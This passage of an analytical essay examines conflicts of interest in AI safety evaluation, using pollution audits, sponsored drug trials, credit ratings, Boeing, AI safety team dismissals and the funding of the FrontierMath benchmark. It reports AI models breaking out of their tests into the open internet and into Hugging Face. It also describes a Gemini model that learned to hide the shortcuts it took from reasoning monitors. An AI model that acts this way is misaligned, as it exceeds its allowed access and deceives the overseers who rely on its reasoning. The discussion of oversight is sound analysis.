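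The experiment has limits. A few very dirty plants under the old rules account for part of the fall in pollution, which shrinks to 0.14 or 0.11 standard deviations if the most extreme readings are capped, though Duflo and her colleagues had other evidence that those readings were real. They also tested the changes as a package, so they could not separate their effects. Reported pollution jumped when bonuses for accuracy began, which suggests that the bonuses had their own effect, but they began at every plant under the new rules at the same time. Over a longer period, the people repeating the measurements might also have begun to collude with the auditors.

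The regulator was persuaded. It approved the changes in 2012 and put them into effect in January 2015, according to 3ie (2019), which funds evaluations of development programmes. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study by the research network behind the trial, describes software that now assigns auditors at random across the state. Plants still pay, but the price is fixed and they do not choose the auditor. Most current proposals for licensed AI auditors would keep the arrangement that failed in Gujarat. The Institute for Law and AI's *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects that developers would typically choose and pay their own certifiers.

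### Company-sponsored medical research

Medical researchers have measured the effect differently, by comparing studies that manufacturers funded with studies they did not. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a review of 75 papers that made such comparisons for drugs and medical devices, found that company-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to report that the product worked (95 percent confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37). If 50 of every 100 independent studies favoured a product, about 64 of every 100 sponsored ones would. Sponsored studies were also 1.34 times as likely to reach favourable overall conclusions (1.19 to 1.51). The reviewers rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for results and low for conclusions. Only four papers had usable figures on harms, and the confidence interval of 0.64 to 2.93 is too wide to show whether sponsored studies differ on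 them.

The sponsored studies did as well as the others on random assignment and follow-up, and better on blinding, which means keeping patients or doctors from knowing who got which treatment. But their conclusions agreed with their own results less often. The reviewers concluded that the bias comes from something the standard checklists for study quality do not measure. Likewise, an AI developer could run a safety test carefully and still report a biased result.

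Part of the gap has an innocent explanation. Companies mostly pay for trials of products they already have reason to believe in, so an honest sponsor should succeed more often than average. This could account for some of the favourable results, but it can't easily explain why conclusions would be more favourable than the results justify.

Even if the explanation is innocent, a result that nearly always comes out one way carries little information. In *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022*, 279 of 303 trials funded entirely by industry (92.1 percent) favoured the sponsor, compared with 80.1 percent of trials with mixed funding. If a reader expects a favourable result 92 percent of the time, that result can raise the probability of any hypothesis by a factor of at most 1/0.92, or about 1.09. Someone who was 80 percent sure that a drug worked could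 end up no more than 87 percent sure. The same limit applies to safety reports if almost every model that reaches publication has passed.

The effect does not appear everywhere. *Association of industry sponsorship and positive outcome in randomised controlled trials* counted 11 studies of sponsorship in surgery, of which five found a link. *Association between funding source, methodological quality and research outcomes* found no significant link in 67 trials of additives to infant formula, although only 11 of those trials had declared independent funding, too few to rule out a moderate effect. In animal tests of statins, which lower cholesterol, *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* found larger benefits in independent studies than in industry ones. A plausible reason is that a company deciding whether to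 pay for expensive human trials wants accurate results. The industry studies still drew favourable conclusions more often, in 18 of 19 cases against 21 of 28 for the independent studies.

### Credit ratings

A credit rating is a closer commercial parallel to a paid AI audit. Rating agencies grade how likely a borrower is to repay a bond. Investors used to pay for the grades, but Moody's began charging the bonds' issuers in 1970 and S&P followed in 1974. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2011), in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?*, compared the two agencies' grades for the same bonds. Moody's ratings were higher than S&P's while only Moody's charged issuers, and the difference disappeared after S&P switched. S&P's ratings rose by about a fifth of a rating category on average, and only for bonds whose issuers probably paid higher fees or had more to gain from a better grade. The increase saved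 an issuer roughly $51,000 a year in interest at 1974 prices.

The comparison with Moody's rules out a general improvement in bonds as the cause, but it doesn't show which agency's ratings were right. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) examines the same two switches and finds that the agencies paid by issuers became relatively more accurate and timely at predicting default. The proposed explanation is that a paying client shares more private information with its rater, which would mean S&P's higher ratings were better informed.

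Both findings can be true, because the same contract can give an evaluator access and make them more lenient. An AI evaluator who needs a developer's permission to test an unreleased model is in much the same position.

Changing who pays also doesn't remove every conflict. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) describes research in which ratings tended to favour the positions of the investors who paid for them, though scrutiny from sophisticated investors in the rated company reduced the bias. *Information Acquisition and Rating Agencies*, a theoretical paper, puts more blame on regulators' reliance on ratings than on who pays. If a good rating brings a legal or regulatory benefit, an issuer will want it even if no investor believes it. An AI developer would likewise want a safety certificate that shielded it in court, even if nobody believed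 the certificate.

Duflo and colleagues cite research by Griffin and Tang on a single rating agency, in which the surveillance team judged complex debt securities more accurately than the business-oriented team that rated them. The gap between the two teams' judgments predicted later downgrades. Both teams worked for the same employer, so the difference plausibly came from how close each was to the sale.

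### Boeing and the 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets some manufacturers do part of its certification work through employees who act as FAA representatives. The government still writes the standards and can overrule the company, so this system is stronger than an AI developer's self-certification.

Self-certification failed badly with Boeing's 737 MAX. The aircraft's new flight-control software, MCAS, could push the nose down without any command from the pilots. The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* (2020) explains that MCAS took its readings from only one of two sensors, and that faulty readings set it off on Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people. Boeing had already seen one of its test pilots take more than 10 seconds to respond in a simulator when MCAS activated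 by itself, a condition the pilot called "catastrophic". Federal guidelines assume a response within four seconds. The committee found that Boeing withheld this result from the FAA, its customers and their pilots. According to Business Jet Traveler, a Boeing employee authorised to act for the FAA had raised concerns inside the company in 2016 but did not pass them on to the agency.

The Department of Transportation OIG, the inspector general that audits the FAA, found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process, so an audit that checked only compliance would have passed Boeing. But the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash, and Boeing's structure did not ensure that the employees acting for the FAA were adequately independent.

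Boeing's recent record is better. The FAA stopped it from issuing airworthiness certificates, the final confirmation that an individual aircraft is safe to fly, for the 737 MAX in 2019 and the 787 in 2022. From September 2025, Boeing and the FAA issued the certificates on alternate weeks. The FAA (2026) reported comparable findings on production quality whoever issued them, and returned the job to Boeing in July 2026.

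The alternating weeks were a sensible test and are evidence that a company's own inspectors can do as well as the government's. But Boeing presumably knew that the FAA was comparing the results, and the FAA announced its conclusion without publishing figures. The test also concerned the quality of finished aircraft, whereas MCAS was a fault in a design that the FAA had approved.

### Four channels of bias

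These cases involve different kinds of bias, and a check that catches one can miss the others. *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (Medical Xpress, 2017) gives the Cochrane reviewers' list, which runs from the framing of a study's question to "spin" in its conclusions. Most of these biases work through the choice of question, the choice of comparison, the slanting of results or outright suppression.

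A company can choose a convenient question and then answer it honestly. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* reports that 40 percent of a sample of research projects sponsored by the food industry dealt with lack of exercise and 10 percent with highly processed foods. Every one of those projects could be sound. In 1937 an American medicine, Elixir Sulfanilamide, killed more than 100 people. Its maker had tested it for appearance, fragrance and flavour, but not for toxicity. In the arithmetic above, a test that never looks for a danger has a likelihood ratio of 1 for that danger, however well the company runs it. Repeating the test won't expose the problem. OpenAI made a similar choice when it took persuasion off its list of tested risks in 2025, though it did so openly and gave its reasons.

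The choice of comparison works similarly. A 2006 overview of clinical trials, cited in the same article on industry and health research, found that most industry-funded trials compared the drug with a placebo, another drug from the same company, or a different dose of the same drug. A drug can do well in all of these comparisons without being as good as its rivals. OpenAI's comparison of Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol showed that the newer model resisted attempts to get past its refusals better, but not whether it resisted them well enough.

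Shading means reporting a result as somewhat better than it was. Gujarat's auditors did it by reporting readings just under the limit, and the conclusions of sponsored medical studies often seem to be shaded too. AI evaluations leave a lot of room for shading even without dishonesty, as METR's three widely different estimates of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon show. Repeat measurement helps most here, because a second tester with the same instructions ought to get a similar answer.

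When a company suppresses a result, a second tester has nothing to repeat. Boeing's simulator result was in its own records, so only someone with access to them, or an employee willing to talk, could have revealed it. The danger is greatest where one company produces most of the evidence. *Negative pressure wound therapy*, a study of a treatment that applies suction to wounds, notes that a single manufacturer sponsored about two-thirds of the randomised trials, and that the available data were too limited to establish what effect this had. The developer of an unreleased AI model usually produces nearly all of the evidence about it. Publishing test scores selectively is a milder form of suppression.

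### How far the comparisons apply to AI

None of these measurements concerns AI. A study like Cochrane's would need many evaluations of the same AI systems, some paid for by the developers and some not, and models may leave the market before independent researchers can do enough of them. For now, the size of the bias in AI companies' own safety results can only be inferred from other industries.

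Forum AI's *AI Companies Can’t Grade Their Own Homework* confidently concludes, from cases ranging from Chicago's meatpackers to the 737 MAX, that industries usually cannot grade themselves when public safety is at stake. Forum AI works on evaluating AI models and recommends private certifiers, so it is an interested party too. The larger problem is that it draws its cases from disasters, which leaves out any manufacturer that inspected its own products properly for fifty years. Aviation, where regulators routinely delegate safety checks to manufacturers, has an excellent safety record according to the inspector general. That record is partly due to the regulator overseeing the companies, and AI developers mostly lack such a regulator.

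Gujarat differs from AI in a way that favours the developers. Its auditors were often paid less than the readings cost to take, so some of the false reports probably came from skipped work rather than a wish to please the client. Frontier developers, by contrast, spend heavily on testing. OpenAI's red-teamers put thousands of hours into attacking one monitor, and the company published many of their successes. The 35 percent figure is therefore not a reliable estimate of the share of dangerous models that a developer's own tests would catch.

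The lack of settled standards, however, makes a favourable result harder to check in AI. A Gujarat auditor measured dust against a limit of 150 milligrams per cubic metre, and anyone with the same equipment could show that the report was wrong. AI has few such limits. A developer that picks the most flattering of several defensible methods hasn't falsified anything, and a second tester who gets a different answer may have used another method. Repeat visits like Gujarat's would therefore catch less in AI until testers agree on what they are measuring. Brundage and colleagues point out that even the standards for how AI companies should work with outside assessors are at an early stage.

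A favourable result can also go out of date quickly. A drug's chemistry stays the same after its trial, but developers keep adjusting their models and the software around them, and Brundage and colleagues warn that parts of an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks. These changes weaken honest results as well as biased ones. They also strengthen the case for testing by the developer's own staff, who can repeat a test the day after a change.

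Reputation might restrain AI companies more than it restrained Gujarat's auditors, because a few famous developers have more to lose from a false report than dozens of small audit firms the public never hears of. Duflo and her colleagues accept that auditors in concentrated markets generally have better reasons to be accurate. But they add that recent American history suggests even very concentrated markets do not keep reporting reliably honest without a regulator. One of the markets they had in mind was credit rating, which has only a handful of large agencies.

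## Internal ethics and safety teams

How many of its unsafe products a company catches depends largely on the employees who look for faults and on how the company treats them when they find one. AI companies have two main kinds of team for this work. Ethics teams, often called "responsible AI" teams, look for harms such as bias and invasion of privacy and advise the engineers who build products. Safety teams at frontier developers test models for dangerous abilities, train them to refuse harmful requests and try to keep them acting as people intend. Both kinds of team are most useful when they find a problem that will delay or weaken a product whose sales help to pay their wages.

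### What decides a team's power

A safety team's reporting line determines who settles its disputes with the people building the product. In July 2026, OpenAI put its safety teams under Amelia Glaese and expanded her job to vice president of research and safety (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*). A manager in that position can order fixes quickly, but she is also responsible for research progress, and an objection she rejects may go no further.

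Few internal ethics or safety teams can stop a release. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group advises the chief executive, who makes the decision, and most ethics staff have less formal authority than that group. Giving these teams a veto would help, though the executives who appoint their members could choose people unlikely to use it.

A team that can reach the board can appeal when executives reject its advice, because directors have the legal power to dismiss the chief executive. But the board can still lose if the staff support the chief executive. OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, reportedly because they believed he had misled them. According to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*, 95 percent of the staff signed a letter demanding that the board resign and reinstate him, and he soon returned. Fortune (2024) reported that three directors who had focused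 on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most kinds of work, lost their seats.

Safety research also needs computing power, which the same company could use to train its next product. OpenAI promised a fifth of its computing power to its Superalignment team, which it set up in 2023 to work out how to control AI much smarter than people. Jan Leike, who co-led the team, said when he resigned in 2024 that it had been "struggling for compute".

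If an internal team can't publish freely, people outside the company may not learn what it found. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, told Fortune that the company's lobbying staff influenced what was considered appropriate to publish.

Most frontier developers also pay their staff partly in shares. Until 2024, departing OpenAI employees had to agree in writing never to criticise the company in order to keep shares they had already earned, which were often most of their pay. Kokotajlo refused to sign and gave up his shares. When the terms became public, Altman said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's shares and would drop the clause.

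More employees probably stay silent for fear of losing shares than in hope of a higher share price. Suppose an engineer has been promised shares worth $3 million and has yet to earn half of them. A safety delay that lowers the share price by 1 percent costs her $30,000. If the company dismisses her for insisting on the delay, she loses the unearned $1.5 million.

### What ethics staff told interviewers

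Sociologists call the gap between what an organisation announces and what it does "decoupling". *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) looked for this gap in technology companies. The researchers interviewed 25 people, most of whom had worked on responsible AI, at firms with between about 6,000 and several hundred thousand employees. Four worked in machine learning without an ethics role, and the researchers included them to learn how colleagues saw the ethics staff. The researchers also spent about 40 hours at talks, conferences and webinars.

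Colleagues of the ethics staff were mostly friendly, and many said they were happy to help. Difficulties began when an ethics recommendation threatened a launch date. Product managers controlled the time and money, and leaders set launch dates partly to beat investors' expectations. Product teams often asked for advice only after they had trained a model, when changes were expensive. Ethics staff could rarely require anything, so they relied on persuasion. One said she seldom used the words "fairness" or "ethics" and instead offered to help teams "make a better product".

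The companies also rewarded staff for improving metrics such as revenue or monthly users, which ethics work seldom did. An intern at a company that depended on user engagement had to look for proof that slowing the platform down would do less damage than not slowing it. He never saw evidence strong enough to persuade anyone. His team had three bosses in three months, and he couldn't find out which projects others had already tried. Frequent reorganisations like these also broke up the personal relationships that ethics staff relied on to get things done.

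One director who did not work on ethics said he had never needed to consult his company's fairness team, because fairness problems rarely came up. Academics had repeatedly criticised his part of the company for racial bias in its algorithms.

Ali and colleagues do not dismiss the teams as "ethics washing", the practice of employing such staff for show. The staff won changes, but their success depended on whom they knew and which manager they dealt with. They also carried the risk personally. One man left the company where he had started the AI ethics work because he expected to become a whistleblower with no protection.

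The study did not compare products with and without an ethics review, so it can't show how much harm the teams prevented. The researchers approached more than 150 people, and many refused because of nondisclosure agreements or legal advice. The worst experiences may therefore be missing, though frustrated people may have been keener to talk. One of the four authors worked at Google Research, but Ali conducted every interview and disguised the names. Ali and colleagues also cite a survey in which 80 percent of algorithm auditors had made recommendations that clients did not carry out, but that figure doesn't show how often this happened to each auditor.

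The interviews predate the current generation of AI products. Frontier safety teams have a firmer place in the process than these ethics staff did, because their companies have promised to test for certain dangers before release, but the pressure of launch dates persists. *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, a New York Times article published by DT Next, reports that two OpenAI employees emailed top executives months before the company's models broke into Hugging Face, warning that nobody was properly monitoring the newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to move quickly so the models could come out on time, and the employees said no new protections followed. OpenAI said it takes such concerns seriously but needs to "move faster" in improving its security.

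### Dismissals and closures from 2020 to 2026

Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's ethical AI team, left in December 2020 after managers asked her to withdraw a paper on the risks of large language models or remove the names of Google employees from it. She said Google had fired her. Google said she had set conditions for staying and it had accepted her resignation, and it criticised the paper for leaving out relevant research. Two months later Google dismissed her co-lead, Margaret Mitchell, whom it accused of moving confidential files out of the company. Many of the people Ali and colleagues interviewed cited Gebru's departure as evidence of the risk that ethics staff from marginalised backgrounds take.

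In March 2023 Microsoft laid off its ethics and society team, which helped product designers apply the company's AI principles, during a round of 10,000 job cuts. It kept the office that writes its responsible-AI rules and said it had increased the number of people doing such work across its products. Meta broke up its Responsible AI team that November and moved most members to its generative AI work. According to Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024), companies have defended these changes by arguing that safety work should happen throughout the company rather than in an isolated team. Critics reply that a dedicated team is the best way to secure resources and a role in decisions.

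OpenAI has reorganised most often. In April 2024 it fired Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, who had worked on Superalignment, over alleged leaks, according to Silicon UK's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*. Aschenbrenner has said he was really fired for taking security concerns to the board. A month later the Superalignment team's two leaders, Leike and Ilya Sutskever, resigned, and OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its work into other research groups. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Altman agreed that the company had "a lot more to do", and its president, Greg Brockman, wrote that it was willing to delay releases for safety.

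In October 2024, OpenAI closed its AGI Readiness team when the team's head, Miles Brundage, left to work independently. He later became the lead author of *Frontier AI Auditing*.

The Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, lasted longer but changed leaders several times. OpenAI moved its first head, Aleksander Mądry, to other work in July 2024. His successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, left the job in spring 2025 to become an intern on a health project. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* reported that OpenAI had by then spread the work across several teams and put governance under the Safety Advisory Group. Dylan Scandinaro came from Anthropic to lead Preparedness in February 2026 and held the role for about five months.

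In July 2026 OpenAI's head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, left as the company merged safety with research. The Financial Times then reported that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team at the end of the month. OpenAI denied this, telling The Next Web that it had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks and for AI self-improvement, who all reported to its head of safety, Saachi Jain (*OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, 2026). In both accounts, senior staff divide the work by subject, so the dispute is mostly over whether they still form a team. The head of ethics and the chief futurist also left around this time. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) quoted an unnamed source who called the wider executive departures a long-overdue clearing of underperforming leadership.

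According to CTech, OpenAI describes the change as integrating safety more deeply into development. The argument has some merit. The Next Web points out that warnings can pile up in a central team without anyone acting on them, while specialists who sit with the engineers can change the system directly. A few days after the reported closure, OpenAI slowed its work on Astra because of the model's hacking ability, so the company could still restrain itself without a separate team. But the slowdown came weeks after the Hugging Face incident, while regulators and Congress were watching, and OpenAI has not named the person who made the decision.

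Closing a safety team is weak evidence by itself that a company now does less safety work. Budgets and staff numbers from before and after would be better evidence, but companies rarely publish them. Leadership turnover weakens OpenAI's case more. Its Preparedness team had at least three heads in under three years, and a new head needs time to learn which colleagues will listen and which past warnings nobody followed up.

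### Meta's chatbot rules

An ethicist's approval can be a weak safeguard, as a leaked Meta document showed in August 2025. *GenAI: Content Risk Standards*, which was more than 200 pages long, defined what staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when training Meta's chatbots. Reuters reported, in an article Global News ran as *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*, that the standards allowed a chatbot to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". They prohibited only describing children under 13 as sexually desirable. Another passage allowed text arguing that Black people are less intelligent than white people. According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved it, including the company's chief ethicist.

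Meta confirmed the document was authentic. It removed the passages about children after Reuters asked about them, and its spokesman, Andy Stone, called them "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies". He said the company's rules already prohibited sexualised role play between adults and minors, but acknowledged that enforcement had been inconsistent. Meta did not change other passages that Reuters had questioned, and declined to provide the revised document.

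Court papers made public in January 2026 contained messages from Meta staff, which the attorney general of New Mexico had obtained for a lawsuit against the company. Newsmax's *Meta CEO Zuckerberg OK'd Sex-Talking Bots for Minors* (2026), another Reuters report, quotes several. In January 2024 Ravi Sinha, Meta's head of child safety policy, objected to letting adults create romantic characters that were under 18, and Antigone Davis, the global head of safety, agreed. Nick Clegg, then head of global policy, thought the company's approach to sexualised companions was unwise.

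Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, agreed with the staff on some points. According to a message from February 2024, he believed that Meta should block explicit conversations with at least younger teenagers and should stop adults from using under-age characters for romance. But in March one employee wrote that they had "pushed hard" for parental controls that would turn the chatbots off, and that the managers of the AI product had refused, citing Zuckerberg's decision. According to other messages, staff were working on romance chatbots that under-18s could use.

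Stone accused the attorney general of "cherry-picking" and said even these documents showed Zuckerberg ordering limits for younger users. That is a fair reading of the February message, and the filing contains nothing that Zuckerberg wrote himself. But the limits did not hold, and in April 2025 the Wall Street Journal found sexualised under-age characters among Meta's chatbots, more than a year after safety staff had apparently won that point.

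The chief ethicist may have read the passage about children and accepted it, or may have signed a very long document without noticing it. If Meta's account is right and the passage contradicted its policies, a careful reader should have caught it. Either way, the signature gave Meta's managers almost no evidence about whether the rules were safe for children. Several people who worked on child safety had raised related objections in writing, but they lacked the power to insist on changes.

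Outside pressure eventually changed Meta's chatbot rules. Mother Jones' *Leaked docs reveal Meta's crackdown on access to abortion info* (2026) describes rules from September 2025 that prohibit sensual or sexual content with teenagers. They also bar the chatbot from giving teenagers advice about puberty, contraception or consent, and from encouraging them to use condoms or menstrual products. Rules that forbid so much useful information look more like a response to a scandal than the work of child welfare specialists. In January 2026 Meta suspended teenagers' access to its AI companions until it had built a new version.

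### The OpenAI dismissals of October 2026

Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang worked on safety at OpenAI, and two of them were directly involved in its dealings with METR, the outside evaluator that investigated the Hugging Face break-in. Korbak was METR's main technical contact. He had complained internally that METR would not get enough access, while Glaese wanted to keep outsiders from seeing OpenAI's intellectual property. *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal article in Hindustan Times, gives the fullest account of what followed.

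The three also worried about monitoring. Current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and staff can read it for signs of misbehaviour. Some new designs let a model do more of its thinking without writing it down. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the safety research group Redwood Research, drafted a proposal that companies should avoid such designs. Balesni circulated it at OpenAI and wrote a similar one, which he discussed with a senior executive and a board member. He says he sent Greenblatt a version without company secrets after OpenAI authorised him to speak to Greenblatt. METR also hired Greenblatt as a contractor for its investigation.

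On 1 September the news site The Information reported that Astra used a technique that made it more powerful and revealed less of its thinking. To find the source of the leak, OpenAI's security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones. They found that some of the researchers had used disappearing messages in chats with Greenblatt on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. A week later, OpenAI called the three into simultaneous meetings and fired them.

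Each of the three reported a different reason. Korbak says OpenAI objected to how he communicated with METR, gave no details and put nothing in writing. Balesni says OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked intellectual property. Wang says the company's reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. In posts quoted in Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s ironic credibility problem*, she wrote that OpenAI had given her the access for recruiting, that she had asked the IT staff to remove it, and that she reported the mistake within minutes of opening a sensitive message. All three deny sharing confidential information outside the company, and Greenblatt denies passing any to The Information.

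OpenAI maintains that the three broke clear policies on sensitive information and that it did not fire them for raising concerns. It told NPR that each had violated policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator (*Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, KJZZ, 2026). A spokeswoman told the Wall Street Journal that using Signal, which was not an approved channel, was not the only reason for the firings. She also said OpenAI did not object to Wang's access to the inbox in itself, so it is unclear what it did object to. METR declined to comment.

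Some of the evidence favours OpenAI. The design of an unreleased model is a valuable secret, someone had apparently leaked part of such a design, and self-deleting messages make it impossible to check who said what. OpenAI had also tolerated blunt criticism. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, Korbak had written publicly that he was unhappy with much of what the company did and glad that he was allowed to say so. Wang had signed a petition for slower AI development, but so had nearly 1,400 others, and Altman later endorsed the idea.

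Other evidence favours the researchers. OpenAI has not publicly identified any secret that they mishandled. Talking to METR was Korbak's job, and Balesni says he had permission for his conversations. The three were among the OpenAI staff who worked most closely with outside safety groups, and they lost their jobs together, weeks after METR published a damaging report. As Understanding AI points out, a company that had fired people for raising safety concerns would have strong reasons not to admit it. OpenAI's denial is therefore weak evidence, since it is about as likely whether or not the company retaliated.

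It is also plausible that neither side is lying. OpenAI may have sincerely enforced its secrecy rules against people whose work required them to talk to outsiders every day, although nobody had clearly defined the limits. In their letter to the board's Safety and Security Committee, the researchers asked OpenAI to set out how employees may work with outside safety organisations, which supports this reading. They also asked OpenAI to keep its promise to bring outside assessors into the company and to keep its models' reasoning readable. OpenAI said it strongly agreed with the recommendations.

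The effect on other staff doesn't depend on which account is true. Korbak says that former colleagues are now afraid to raise safety concerns or talk to third parties. He has a stake in the dispute, but a reasonable employee who had read only the public statements couldn't tell which conversations were safe to have. Outside evaluators need to talk to staff to learn where to look. On 16 November OpenAI announced new assessments by METR and three other organisations, and Mother Jones reported that in many cases the company can choose which staff the assessors speak to.

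Twenty House Democrats asked OpenAI what the researchers had shared, with whom, and why that justified dismissal (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*). They also asked Altman to promise not to fire employees who share safety information.

### When internal teams publish bad news

Internal teams do publish results that embarrass their employers. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) describes a mistake in one of Google's training runs. Google meant to penalise a model for taking shortcuts in its tasks, but accidentally applied the penalty to the model's written reasoning as well. The model then discussed shortcuts openly 61 percent less often, which could have passed for better behaviour, but the penalty had taught it not to mention the shortcuts it took. The share of its shortcuts that went unmentioned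 rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

This is valuable evidence, and probably only Google's own staff could have produced it, since an outsider would not have known that the penalty had been applied in the wrong place. The finding was also relatively easy to publish. The error was an accident, so no executive had to defend it as a decision, and the finding supported Google's existing policy of not penalising what models write in their reasoning. It also strengthened a position the company shared with its rivals, as researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta had jointly argued in 2025 for keeping that reasoning readable.

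Gebru's paper had none of these advantages. It questioned whether companies should keep building ever larger language models, which Google planned to do in both its business and its research.

OpenAI published its most damaging report on itself after outsiders already knew about the problem. *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* (Metz and Stone) summarises the report, a timeline of the Hugging Face incident released in August 2026. In late May, weeks before the break-in, an internal team had noticed that models under test had reached the open internet, and OpenAI conceded that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner. When the timeline was published, Hugging Face and Congress knew of the attack and METR was investigating it, so if OpenAI had said nothing, others would have told the story.

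The timeline was candid about the models and the missed signals, but it left out the two employees' warnings about monitoring and the executives' decision to proceed. These became public only when the New York Times reported them in September. According to Constantin, the House Democrats complained that OpenAI's 31 August letter to Congress had also left out the warnings.

These few cases suggest that companies find it easier to publish a model's failures than to name the manager who set a warning aside. They also publish good and bad news side by side. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, thezvi praises Google's 217-page safety report for its length but complains that it compares the new model with different predecessors on different measures, so that the new model always comes out better. Outsiders can't count unpublished findings, so the published ones don't show how often companies follow their internal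 teams' advice.

### Safeguards

One remedy is an internal audit department, which large listed companies usually have to check whether they follow their own controls. Its head normally reports to a committee of the board, which also has a say in the head's appointment, pay and dismissal. An AI developer could use such auditors to check whether the safety team ran the tests it had promised, whether executives saw the objections and what they did about them. The auditors would not need to be AI researchers, because they would not be judging a model's abilities. At OpenAI, they could have shown the board the two employees' emails before the tests went ahead.

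Reporting directly to the board has worked elsewhere. In 2002 internal auditors at the American telephone company WorldCom found $3.8 billion of expenses wrongly recorded as investments. The finance chief, who had arranged this and was the head auditor's day-to-day boss, asked her to postpone the audit. She went to the board's audit committee instead, and the company fired him within weeks. But Wells Fargo, an American bank, also had internal auditors while its branch staff opened very large numbers of accounts that customers had not asked for. The right to report to the board helps only if the auditors look in the right place and the directors act on the findings.

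The credit rating agencies offer somewhat better evidence that separation helps, because the surveillance team judged securities more accurately than colleagues closer to the sale. No one has measured the effect of internal audit at AI developers. It would also be weaker against a chief executive who controls the board or whom the staff would quit to follow, as OpenAI's directors found in 2023.

Other safeguards address the fear of dismissal. A board committee could review any plan to fire safety staff before it takes effect, and the company could be required to give its reasons in writing. Neither step would stop a company from dismissing someone who had leaked secrets. In the OpenAI case, they would have given the directors a chance to examine the evidence before any dismissal of the three researchers took effect. Whistleblower laws protect some disclosures, but employees who think a release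 is unsafe often want to raise their concerns inside the company, or with an evaluator it has invited, long before they have a violation to report.

Clear rules about what employees may tell outsiders are even easier to adopt. When Anthropic agreed in October 2026 to give METR's staff access close to an employee's, it told its own employees to share information with METR's staff except in listed categories, such as the design of its models. Under that rule, Anthropic researchers can at least know in advance which subjects to avoid.

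## Who pays for benchmarks and who can see the questions

AI companies write many of the safety tests they report, but the scores that attract the most attention often come from benchmarks that outside organisations build. AI developers are among the few willing to fund those organisations.

A developer that pays for a benchmark can get up to four things in return. It may influence the design, for example by steering the questions towards subjects its models do well on. It may own the questions and so decide who else can use them. It may see them before its model is tested. It may also control whether the public learns who paid or what the scores were.

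A company that influences a benchmark's design can get an accurate score on a test that suits it. If the company has seen the questions, its score can be misleading even when the test is good. If it controls what is disclosed, the score doesn't change, but readers don't know to discount it.

### FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a set of mathematics problems that Epoch AI, a research institute that measures AI progress, announced in November 2024. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours, and the hardest take days. Epoch kept nearly all of them unpublished so that they would not end up in models' training data. On 20 December 2024, OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had scored 25.2 percent, when earlier models had scored no more than 2 percent. The same day, Epoch first disclosed that OpenAI had supported the benchmark, in a one-line acknowledgement in the fifth update of its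 paper, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*.

In January 2025 a contractor complained publicly that Epoch AI had not told the mathematicians who wrote problems for its FrontierMath benchmark about OpenAI's involvement. Epoch then set out the terms in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. It had the questions and solutions for all but 50, for which it would get only the questions. Epoch could test any company's model and publish the result, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to show the problems to anyone else. It also needed permission to reveal OpenAI's involvement. Epoch had asked for that permission before it announced the benchmark in November 2024, and OpenAI agreed only shortly before the launch of o3.

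OpenAI owned the problems, saw them early and controlled the disclosure of its own role. Its influence over the design is less clear. Epoch credited it with technical expertise as well as money, but did not specify how that expertise had shaped the problems.

TechCrunch's *AI benchmarking organization criticized for waiting to disclose funding from OpenAI* (2025) quoted Carina Hong, a mathematics student at Stanford, who said six significant contributors had not known OpenAI would have exclusive access to the benchmark. Most of them told her they were not sure they would have taken part if they had known. The six were a small share of the more than 60 mathematicians who worked on the problems, but Epoch conceded that many contributors were unaware of the arrangement.

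Meyer (2025), in *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’: OpenAI’s critics seize on math benchmarking scandal*, reported that Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, apologised and said the contract had prevented an earlier disclosure. Epoch was more critical of itself in a fuller statement, acknowledging that the contract had never stopped it from telling contributors that an AI company was paying for the work.

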